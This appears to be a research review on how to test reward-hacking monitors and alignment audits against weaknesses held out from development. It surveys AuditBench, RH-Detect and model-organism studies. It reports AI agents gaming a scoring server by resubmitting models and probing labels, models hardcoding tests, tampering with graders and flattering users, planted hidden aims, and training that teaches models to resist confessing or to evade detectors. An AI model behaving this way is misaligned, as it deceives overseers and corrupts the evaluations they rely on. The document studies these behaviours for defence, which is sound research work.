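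The researchers withheld the correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model from the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict, at roughly ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

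The researchers had kept mathematics and coding datasets out of this search, and they then tested two of the agents' chat methods on them, allowing themselves to retune settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which announced the study, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which Wen and colleagues found were much weaker for code.

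They also tried a method that had scored 0.78 on chat in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The researchers think they may have drawn too weak a signal from the model. They made only one attempt, so a better adaptation might still work.

A test set can differ from the development data and still allow the same shortcuts. When agents worked directly on mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so a method could score well without using the weak teacher. On coding, they could group solutions by the model that wrote them and learn which groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues report that methods built on such patterns also did well on test problems from outside the training distribution. Those problems were different or harder, but they still contained the patterns.

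The second study used a broader score and withheld more information from the agents. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tasked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents with reducing ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time in small open models. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

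The agents knew the names of the benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but they never received the test questions. A further benchmark for each fault was hidden from them. On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all of the Petri audits. For these last two tests, the researchers had chosen whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark. They therefore treat Petri, which they did not use for selection in these runs, as the final test.

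Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When one team optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9 and 2.0 per cent on two benchmarks that the team had not optimised for. Three teams then worked on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and each optimised for a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero. Developers who tune a monitor on a single family of weaknesses could likewise see little or no improvement on other families.

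Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points in the rankings. For deception, where a lower Petri score is better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the ranking 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding methods scored 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking. This would be consistent with luck deciding much of the order at the top, but four audited methods per fault are too few to tell.

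Some agents deliberately relied on luck. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. Selection also complicates the comparison with people. The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 human researchers, but Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

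In a larger experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents had to improve ten safety measures at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the same check. The best acceptable submission scored 21.61. An agent that tuned a monitor on its detection rate alone would probably find a similar shortcut and make the monitor flag almost everything. Developers can prevent this by making false alarms on control variants lower the score.

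Finally, Chen and colleagues tried a production-scale model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, against 72 per cent for the released model. Both figures come from the Petri audit whose score the agent was optimising, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to a different test. Anthropic says it did not check whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

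## When is a weakness really held out?

Test organisers can withhold a weakness from developers to different degrees. They might change only the prompts, or they might use a weakness that nobody planted. A good score means more the further the test is from what the developers tuned on, so it helps to rank tests by this distance.

### The ladder of separation

Suppose developers have tuned a monitor on the hardcoding variant described earlier, whose evaluator ran only the two tests in the prompt. The smallest change the organisers can make is to give the same variant new programming problems. A monitor that had only memorised the solutions in its development set would no longer score well. But one that searches the code for values from the prompt still would, because the variant hardcodes its answers to the new problems in the same way.

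A new instance of the same family removes that shortcut. The organisers could train another variant against an evaluator that runs a hundred hidden tests, all on lists of three numbers. The second-largest of three numbers is also the median, so a program that returns the median passes every test but fails on most longer lists. That program contains no copied values, so a monitor that flags it must be doing more than matching values. The monitor may still depend on a sign common to incomplete checks, such as code that handles fewer cases than the task describes.

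With a new family of weaknesses, even that sign may disappear. If the judge rewards long comments, for example, the variant's programs may be entirely correct. To detect the fault, a monitor must then respond to something that different kinds of reward hacking share, perhaps remarks about the grader in the model's written reasoning.

The organisers can also change the planting route, the training procedure that puts the fault into the model. They might return to hardcoding but teach it through example solutions, or through documents about a model that hardcodes, instead of reinforcement learning against a degraded evaluator. A good score then rules out that the monitor is relying on traces of one training procedure. Because the route can change while the family stays the same, the ladder is not strictly a single scale. A test with a new family and the old route does not show whether the monitor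 depends on the route.

Natural weaknesses rank highest, such as having only about three tests per task in the original MBPP collection. A method can't succeed on them by relying on features that only planted weaknesses have, but the answer key is usually less certain.

### Withheld from the model or from the auditor?

A weakness can also be called "held out" without specifying who was kept from seeing it. In an auditing game earlier in 2025, four human teams investigated a model that exploited the biases of reward models and concealed this aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt that model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

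The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing about 50 biases. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and penalise health advice that sends the user to a doctor. The researchers then sampled six answers to each of many ordinary prompts, telling the model to maximise the reward model's score in four of the six. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and this count alone was the reward.

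The researchers used these scores for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Each pair combined one of the two highest-scoring answers with one of the two lowest-scoring. The researchers tried to keep five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which an answer exploited one of them or could have.

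The researchers tested five of the trained biases and all five withheld ones with 100 prompts each. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often. Plain fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained biases, but the model exploited the withheld ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

An imperfect filter may explain the difference. Suppose the chocolate bias is one of the five, and the filter misses an onion soup recipe without chocolate. Plain fine-tuning on that recipe teaches the model to leave chocolate out. DPO learns only from the contrast between two answers, so if neither recipe contains chocolate, the pair teaches nothing about chocolate but may still reward the model for exploiting other biases. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. If it is right, anyone who withholds a weakness from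 training should also check for examples where the weakness could have appeared but didn't, because they can teach the model to avoid it.

The documents had described the five biases, so they were not new to the model. In a harder test, the researchers introduced unfamiliar biases through news articles in the prompt. The model exploited a preference only slightly more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than when the article attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For an earlier version of the model, based on Claude Haiku, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training.

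All of these tests measure whether the model generalises, not whether an auditor does. An auditor who has read the list of biases would notice chocolate in an onion soup recipe whether or not the preference training had included recipes. To test the auditor, organisers need to withhold biases from the people who develop the auditing method. Even then, most of the 50 biases are preferences for some surface feature, so a withheld one would usually be another example of a kind the developers already know.

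There is also some evidence that the model handles many of the biases through a common mechanism. The researchers examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, wrote unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also on the documents that had described the biases. If developers used the trained biases to build a detector from this feature, it might therefore find withheld ones without being any more capable. It might also raise many false alarms, because in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. The researchers did not run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden aim.

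### Habits that cross families

Splitting weaknesses by family assumes that a model trained on one weakness learns to exploit only that weakness. However, the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained to tamper with a grader later hardcoded answers to ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the hardcoded share rose from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3 per cent after fine-tuning and rose to 17 per cent only after reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward.

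Habits can also spread between tasks that differ more than that. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while escaping a detector. Training on coding tasks alone raised the model's rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent on a test of whether a model keeps to correct answers when the user disagrees. Training on sycophancy alone raised its rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. The reward also depended on escaping the detector, so habits might spread more or less under ordinary training against a degraded evaluator. But in their survey, Wang and colleagues interpret the wider literature similarly: a model that learns one exploit can come to follow whatever signal an evaluator makes easiest to optimise.

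Development and held-out families are less separate when a variant trained to have one weakness also develops another. Suppose the developers see only grader tampering, and the organisers hold out incomplete checks. If the tampering variant also hardcodes, the developers will have unintentionally tuned their monitor on hardcoded programs. A good score on the held-out family would then be weak evidence that the monitor can detect unfamiliar faults. The answer key also becomes less reliable, because an auditor who correctly reports that a code-trained variant is sycophantic may be marked wrong.

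Organisers can reduce both problems by testing every variant for the habits of every family before dividing the families. Families whose variants show each other's habits should go on the same side of the split. Based on the figures from Beigi and colleagues, cheating on code and sycophancy would have to stay together. This grouping leaves fewer separate families to test on.

### Why the planting route has to vary

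Two models can show the same fault equally often, yet a detector can find it much more easily in one than in the other. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless habits: acting on eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training techniques to plant each habit in small models of about one billion parameters.

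Six of the techniques add the habit to a finished model. The training data can be preference pairs, example conversations or documents that convey the habit indirectly, and each type can be used alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh technique, integrated training, is closer to how a fault might arise in practice. The researchers altered part of the public preference data from the model's original training and reran that training stage.

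A more frequent habit is easier to find with any technique, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data to make the habit about equally frequent across variants. On prompts meant to trigger the habit, nearly all variants came within six percentage points of the integrated variant. AuditBench also varied the training but did not match the strength of the behaviour. The researchers also gave ordinary outputs to a language model that had not been told about the habits. It could often guess the habit of two submarine models, so they excluded those two from the main results.

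They then applied four methods that read or alter a model's internal activity to 61 models. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. In the main tests, the methods could compare the model with the planted habit to its original, which makes the task easier. Scores still varied widely between variants of the same habit, and the ranking of the techniques changed from one habit to another. Only integrated training had a fairly steady effect. Its variants had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with the activation oracle and with steering, which pushes the model's activity in a chosen direction and examines the resulting text.

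Chance in training does not seem to explain the spread. Shuffling the training data for the cake models hardly changed their scores, although these models were hard to read under most conditions, so there was limited room for change. The source of the training data mattered more. Submarine models trained on synthetic text were generally harder to read than models trained on text from existing datasets, even though both showed the habit equally often.

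Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had recommended to make planted faults less conspicuous, did not reliably lower the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two and changed little in four.

A further training step had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models on transcripts from the planted models, which served as teachers, always starting from a different base model. The activation oracle identified the habit in 16.3 per cent of the students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 per cent of the directly trained models. For students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs, the figure was 5.6 per cent. One possible reason is that purpose-written training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers, so it may pick up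 the habit without that trace.

The training route may also change the fault itself. Khalifa and colleagues' two hacking models behaved differently. The first rewrote the checking file, and the second moved the target. The researchers attribute this difference to worked solutions that only the first model had seen. When they sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely text, the hack rate fell by 11.3 percentage points for the first model and 0.7 for the second. However, the models also differed in size, and the larger one did not learn to hack by reinforcement learning alone, so the same model can't be compared under both routes.

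This is a problem for a test that changes the family and the route together. Suppose a detector does well on hardcoding variants planted by reinforcement learning and badly on flattering variants planted through documents. The organisers can't tell whether the unfamiliar fault or the unfamiliar training caused the drop. To find out, they need to test both hardcoding and flattery with each route. Two routes may still be too few, given how much the ranking of techniques changed from habit to habit.

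The lottery study provides only limited evidence about degraded evaluators because its models were very small, their habits were harmless, and none of the seven techniques used reinforcement learning against a flawed judge. The researchers expect that faults planted at other stages of training could leave different traces, so future tests should compare reinforcement learning with other ways of planting faults.

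### Side effects of planting

Training a model to show one fault can damage it elsewhere, and a detector may respond to that damage instead of the fault. *How to train your model organism* compares models with planted faults to the original models on general knowledge, conversation quality and reasoning style. Two of the lottery's cake models showed their habit about 71 per cent of the time, but one of them repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

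The logit lens is a method that translates a model's internal activity into likely words. Across 19 of the lottery's models, it recovered the habit better from those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their conversational quality (0.61). Some models may therefore have seemed hard to audit because training had damaged them.

The direction varied. The researchers also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in a model that answered medical questions. Among the models with the race bias, a method that reads internal activity found more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the models with the gender bias, it found less in those with better conversational quality. All of these results are correlations, so they don't show that the damage itself changed how easily the methods found the bias.

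Mixing general chat data into the training, the usual remedy, can leave traces of its own. It made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons. One chat collection contained a lot of formatted text, and 11.1 per cent of the resulting reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. A detector tuned on such variants could learn to detect bullet lists. Moving the planted model's weights part of the way back towards the original worked better. In one example, the bias appeared as often as before when the researchers kept 80 per cent of the change, and fell below their threshold at 60 per cent or less.

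Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, describes a more direct giveaway in AuditBench. The team generated 18,584 texts from 14-billion-parameter Qwen models that had learned their behaviours from documents. Of these, 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4, the fictional AI system in those documents, or Nexus, its fictional developer, although no system prompt had introduced either name. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41 per cent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as fact. That is roughly 3 per cent of all the texts, so an auditor who sampled two hundred could expect to see the hidden behaviour described this way about six times.

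In a comment on the note, another research group claimed that an auditor using a tool for finding such leaks had an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, higher than with any other tool tested there. The group had not yet published that result. If it holds up, the score is impressive, but it is weak evidence about natural faults, because a model whose fault arose by accident would have no documents about that fault to leak.

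Arcadia Alignment also found that most of the models it tested with planted habits followed instructions less well and had less consistent preferences than the original models. Some of the Qwen models also produced malformed reasoning. One of AuditBench's developers replied that the malformed reasoning probably came from training those models in a format without reasoning, and that the benchmark's core results used Llama models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. On that view, most of the evidence for general damage is weak, but the planted habits are still too conspicuous for a demanding test of audits.

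Closely matched controls can expose a detector that relies on side effects of planting a weakness. If the weakness was planted through training documents about PRISM-4, the control could be trained on the same number of PRISM-4 documents that describe no fault. A detector that responds only to leaked documents would flag both models.

### Held-out detectors

A detector can also be held out if nobody has used it to train the model under test, whether or not the detector's developers have seen the weakness. Withholding a weakness tests whether a detector can find unfamiliar weaknesses, while withholding a detector from training tests whether it still works on a model that has learned to satisfy other detectors.

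Training can weaken a detector even when the detector is not used in that training. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to resist questioning by an automated interrogator. They then tried two techniques that they had not used in this training. In one, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, and in the other, it continued a passage about an assistant with strange habits. Both techniques had revealed the model's hidden aim before the resistance training but almost never did afterwards.

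In July 2026, Aether Research reported a similar effect among detectors of reward hacking. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by hardcoding, and lowered its reward when one detector rated an answer as suspicious. Other detectors scored the same answers without influencing the training. In some runs, these detectors became worse at telling hacks from honest solutions.

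In one run, training against a weak language-model monitor reduced a stronger monitor's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The trained model had begun to praise its own code at great length, whether the program was correct or hardcoded. The stronger monitor still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it now rated many honest solutions as suspicious too. The samples were small, and every run used the same starting model and environment, so the experiment shows that such damage can occur but gives only a rough idea of how often. Training against a strong monitor tended to improve most of the other detectors.

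Aether Research recommends that anyone who relies on a held-out detector have theoretical or experimental grounds to believe it will keep working throughout training. Checking the detector several times during a run is more likely to reveal a gradual decline than checking it once at the end. But if developers stop or restart runs because of those checks, they begin to select models that pass the detector, and it is no longer fully held out.

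## Do detectors do worse on kinds of weakness they were not developed on?

Detectors often score lower on unfamiliar material, but existing tests rarely show that an unfamiliar weakness is the reason. New material usually differs in other ways too, such as the task, the format and the model that produced it, and it may be harder.

Computer vision provides an older example. Researchers test image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. In 2021, another group built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C were less robust on the new set, which suggests that they were partly fitted to the old one.

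### New problems from a familiar dataset

The easiest test of a detector uses new problems from the dataset it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts at competitive programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in two environments. The model could edit the tests in one environment but only its own solution in the other. Their detector combines simple features of the finished files with the model's internal states while it writes. They trained it on attempts at 375 problems and measured an AUROC of 0.997 on attempts at 315 others.

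That score is close to perfect, but both environments appeared in training, and 98.2 per cent of the shortcuts in the editable part of the test set involved changing the tests. The score therefore shows that the detector works on new problems, but not whether it would detect flattery or padded essays.

Even within this dataset, a detector can fail when the model, the environment and the kind of cheating are all familiar and only the outcome of the cheating changes. As described earlier, monitors trained only on successful hacks tended to rate failed attempts as less suspicious than clean solutions. This is probably because failed attempts were labelled clean in training, so the monitors learned to give them low scores. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison, training only on the editable environment and matching the coverage of positive examples. Monitors trained on successes still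 scored 0.44 or 0.18 on attempts, depending on the type of monitor, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 for monitors trained on attempts.

### A benchmark built from eleven datasets

RH-Detect, which Quan and colleagues built, covers much more ground. It converts parts of eleven public datasets into one format, 92,761 rows in all, and sorts them into six categories of behaviour:

- output style gaming, such as padding an answer with flattering adjectives;
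- sycophancy;
- evaluation gaming, such as hardcoding the expected results;
- environment exploitation, such as changing the timeout setting when tests time out, instead of fixing the code;
- reward tampering, which means rewriting the code that computes the reward;
- deception, such as reading the answer from a file and then inventing plausible intermediate guesses.

The main experiments use six of the datasets, including Countdown-Code and School of Reward Hacks. In each, a detector reads a task and a free-form response. Jozdien, named after its publisher's pseudonym, contains hacks on coding problems and literary questions. The Matonski prompts are 50 computing tasks in which the model can copy the expected results from a file. TRACE and MALT contain long transcripts of agents that use tools, and people checked the labels in both. MALT comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI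 models.

Before training any detector, Quan and colleagues tested off-the-shelf language models on all six datasets. These models had no training on the benchmark, so differences in their scores between datasets mostly reflect how hard each dataset is to judge. For the four strongest models with complete results, AUROC was 0.08 to 0.12 lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other four datasets (Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.978 to 0.878). At a cut-off of 0.5, the share of hacks these models caught was about 25 to 28 percentage points lower.

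Accuracy also differed by category. The same four models classified 98 to 100 per cent of the reward-tampering cases correctly, but only 54 to 72 per cent of the environment-exploitation cases, of which there were at most 43. GPT-5 Nano did worse on tampering (58 per cent) than on environment exploitation (79 per cent). So a category can be easy for one detector and hard for another even when neither has been tuned. If a tuned monitor does badly on a new category, its developer can't attribute that to the tuning without knowing how an untuned monitor does on the same category.

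### Leaving out one dataset at a time

The training experiment includes that baseline. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to read a transcript and answer YES for reward hacking or NO for clean behaviour. The detector's score is p(YES)/(p(YES) + p(NO)), where p(YES) and p(NO) are the model's probabilities for each answer. If it gives 0.3 to YES and 0.1 to NO, the score is 0.75.

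They repeated the training six times, each time leaving out a different dataset, training on the other five, and testing only on the one left out. They also kept identical prompts from appearing in both the training and test data, though paraphrases could still appear in both. The "after" figures below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, and the "before" figures come from the same model without the fine-tuning.

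| Left-out dataset | Cases | Categories in it | AUROC before | AUROC after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | Reward tampering | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | Style gaming, evaluation gaming | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | 100 | Evaluation gaming | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | 419 | Deception, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
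| TRACE | 517 | Evaluation gaming, environment exploitation | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Style gaming, evaluation gaming | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average of the six | | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Training on other people's hacks helped on five of the six unfamiliar datasets, but without Jozdien, the mean change over the other five is −0.005. The gains on Matonski and TRACE are no larger than the variation between random seeds. That leaves a large gain on Jozdien, smaller gains on Countdown-Code and probably MALT, and a large loss on School of Reward Hacks.

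AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, and the detectors' probabilities fared worse than their rankings. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 fell on three of the six datasets. On Matonski it fell from 93.0 to 82.7 per cent, although the ranking improved slightly. The average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.550 to 1.373, and on TRACE it rose from 0.822 to 3.707. A developer who chose an alarm threshold on familiar data could therefore get many more errors when using it on new data, even where the AUROC stayed about as high.

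Part of the detector's low score on TRACE may come from a limit on how much text it could read rather than from unfamiliar behaviour. The detector could read only 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), so the researchers cut the middle out of longer transcripts. If the hack happened in the part they cut, the detector never received it. Many TRACE transcripts must be long, because the number of shortened training examples fell from about 670 to 265 when the researchers left out TRACE.

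### How much did familiarity matter?

The table compares a trained detector with an untrained one. A more useful comparison here would be between two trained detectors, only one of which was trained on the dataset being tested. Quan and colleagues do not present their results this way, but another of their experiments makes a rough version of this comparison possible.

In that experiment, the detector was trained on all six datasets and tested on new prompts from the same six. Its AUROC over the whole test set was 0.997, which means that when a hack was paired with a clean answer, the detector ranked the two wrongly in about 0.3 per cent of pairs. School of Reward Hacks supplies about 40 per cent of the cases. If the test set had roughly the same mix, both answers came from that dataset in about 16 per cent of the pairs. Even if all the errors were in those pairs, the detector's AUROC on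 School of Reward Hacks would still be about 0.98.

The detector trained without School of Reward Hacks scored 0.729 on that dataset, at least 0.25 lower than the detector trained with it. For Jozdien, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.97 for the detector trained on it, and the detector not trained on it scored 0.984, so training on Jozdien made almost no difference. The other datasets are too small for the calculation to be informative.

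Some of the loss could come from the smaller training set. The detector trained on all six datasets had 4,073 examples, while the one trained without School of Reward Hacks had 2,354, the fewest of the six detectors that each left out one dataset. Training set size seems unlikely to explain most of the loss, though, since the detector trained without Jozdien had only slightly more examples (2,707) and did very well.

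The way the detector learns also matters. Quan and colleagues trained another version with reinforcement learning, again without School of Reward Hacks. This version reasoned in writing and then stated a probability p that the response was a hack. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean response, so a probability of 0.8 for a real hack earned 0.96. Its AUROC on School of Reward Hacks rose from 0.862 to 0.879. The gain was not statistically significant, and it comes from a single run in which about a third of the final answers on that dataset hit the length limit. But the large drop did not recur, so leaving the dataset out does not always cause one.

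### Why a left-out dataset is not a left-out family

None of these figures shows the effect of leaving a whole family of weaknesses out of training, because the same family can appear in several datasets. School of Reward Hacks consists mostly of style gaming, but the detector trained without it still had examples of style gaming from Jozdien's literary questions and of evaluation gaming from several datasets. The only label this removed completely from training was a subcategory for manipulating a metric. The largest loss in the table therefore occurred on a dataset whose two main categories were both represented in training.

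In other runs, however, training did leave out a whole category, because every reward-tampering case comes from Countdown-Code and every deception case from MALT. These runs are the closest that the experiment comes to holding out a family, and AUROC rose by 0.030 without Countdown-Code and by 0.056 without MALT. Taken at face value, this suggests that an unfamiliar dataset is a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar category.

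There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. In Countdown-Code, the model cheats by removing a check from the test file. The detector could have learned what tampering looks like from TRACE and MALT, which also contain cases in which a model modified the tests, though RH-Detect classifies those as evaluation gaming. The answer key is also unusually simple, because a response counts as a hack exactly when one particular line is missing from the file. Even the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.969, which left little room for training to improve it.

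The categories also describe what the model did, while a weakness family describes what was wrong with the evaluator. Evaluation gaming, for example, includes hardcoded results, which exploit incomplete checks; modified tests, which exploit a grader that the model can alter; and copied answer keys, which exploit leaked answers. A test that held out all of evaluation gaming would therefore hold out three families at once. A test that held out only reward tampering would leave part of the alterable-grader family in training, because modified tests are classed as evaluation gaming.

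A left-out dataset differs from the others in more than the kind of weakness involved. GPT-4o wrote the responses in School of Reward Hacks, Claude Sonnet 4 those in Jozdien, and Claude Opus 4.5 those in TRACE. People checked the labels in some datasets, while Jozdien's have no recorded check. Where a dataset had no clean answer to the same prompt as a hack, Quan and colleagues took one from elsewhere in the dataset, and they acknowledge that it could differ in style for reasons unrelated to hacking. Any of these differences could make a detector fail on a new dataset. A detector could also succeed because the same accidental clue separates hacks from clean answers in several datasets.

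Finally, most of the reward hacks came from ordinary models prompted to cheat, and few if any came from model variants trained against a degraded evaluator. Training may produce less obvious cheating than prompting does, so the results may not carry over to such variants.

### A change of format

The sharpest failure in RH-Detect involved format. Some of its datasets are multiple-choice, and the detector must classify whether a chosen answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, the unwanted answer may be the one of two that agrees with the user's stated opinion. Quan and colleagues trained one detector on each format and tested each detector on both formats.

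| Training data | AUROC on free-form responses | AUROC on multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Free-form responses | 0.997 | 0.445 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Each detector was almost perfect on the format it was trained on and useless on the other, where it did worse than the model had done before training. Too little training data can't be the main reason, because the multiple-choice detector had more than 100,000 training examples.

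This result should not be read as a failure on new kinds of weakness, because evaluation gaming and deception appear in both formats, although sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice one. The two formats require different kinds of detection. A free-form response contains the cheating itself, such as the altered file, while a multiple-choice answer often contains only a letter or a short statement, so the detector has to work out what choosing it implies. The same problem could affect held-out tests. If the organisers' held-out family comes in a new format, a sharp drop in performance may be due entirely to the format.

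Smaller changes to the input also affected performance, and the effect varied by detector. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849, lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, and left that of GPT-5 Nano unchanged at 0.816. A team that chose a transcript format using one detector would have to test it again after switching to another.

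### AuditBench and its six development behaviours

RH-Detect concerns monitors. The nearest equivalent for audits is AuditBench, in which Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the auditing tools on six planted behaviours and then tested them on all fourteen. The six were concern for animal welfare, deference to users, defence of the dignity of objects, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, opposition to AI regulation, and invented citations. The other eight include flattery, hardcoded test cases, and uncritical praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers.

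They tuned on models that had learned these six behaviours from documents or demonstrations and had all received the milder training against confessing. The 56 models therefore fall into four groups.

| | Milder training against confessing | Tougher training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Six development behaviours | 12 models, used for tuning | 12 models |
| Eight other behaviours | 16 models | 16 models |

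Comparing the groups down the left-hand column would show how much a tool's gain depends on familiar behaviours, and comparing them along the top row would show how much it depends on familiar training. The benchmark's overall averages mix all four groups, including the twelve models used for tuning. The paper plots the success rate for each behaviour and tool but gives exact counts for only a few, so readers can't make these comparisons precisely from the published figures.

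The reported counts are suggestive. One of the development behaviours was opposition to AI regulation. On the model that learned it from documents, with the milder training, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat access, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two tools that automatically generate many prompts.

Across the fourteen models of this type, the five tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on average. More than a quarter of that gain, 1.8 points, comes from the oracle's 13 extra successes and the autoencoder's 7 on this one model, and the developers had tuned on its behaviour.

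The result was different for praise of Anthropic's researchers, which was not a development behaviour. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the investigator find it. But with a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that clue. Sheshadri and colleagues chose both behaviours because a tool had made a striking difference, so neither is typical.

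Activation oracles and one form of steering each beat ordinary chat access on eight of the fourteen behaviours. Only six behaviours were used for tuning, so each method must have beaten chat access on at least two it was not tuned on. With sixteen runs per model, some of these gains may be luck, but the methods seem unlikely to fail completely on new behaviours.

### Harder behaviours and harder models

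Differences in difficulty would make the comparison hard to interpret even with exact figures for every behaviour. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were not development behaviours, and the investigator reliably finds them through ordinary conversation because the model shows them in almost every answer. If the investigator already succeeds 95 per cent of the time, even a perfect tool can add only five percentage points, and that small gain on the new behaviours would look like a failure to generalise.

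The development set has easy cases too. With ordinary chat access, the investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17 of 64, and both were in the development set. In their announcement of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues name three behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. Only one of them, secret loyalty, was in the development set. The two sets, with six and eight behaviours, are too small for such differences in difficulty to cancel out.

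An audit may also fail when the tool works on an unfamiliar fault but the agent using it doesn't follow up on what it finds. On the model that hardcodes test cases, which was not used for tuning, the sparse autoencoder gave a good clue by picking out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. But the investigator agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

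Steering towards honesty failed for another reason, which was that the developers tuned it with a quick test that did not measure what an audit needs. They chose its strength on the twelve development models by counting how often the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. In full audits, steering lowered the success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Steered models confessed to faults they did not have, and investigators wasted effort on these. The success rate also fell by 11 percentage points among the document-trained models with milder training, even though nearly half of these were development models.

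Comparing the training routes shows more clearly how far gains can shrink. As reported earlier, tools that use a model's internals helped only on document-trained models that had gone through the milder training. The tougher training was new to the developers, but it also made the models harder to audit. According to the announcement, document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of prompts before any training against confessing, and on about 2 per cent after the tougher training.

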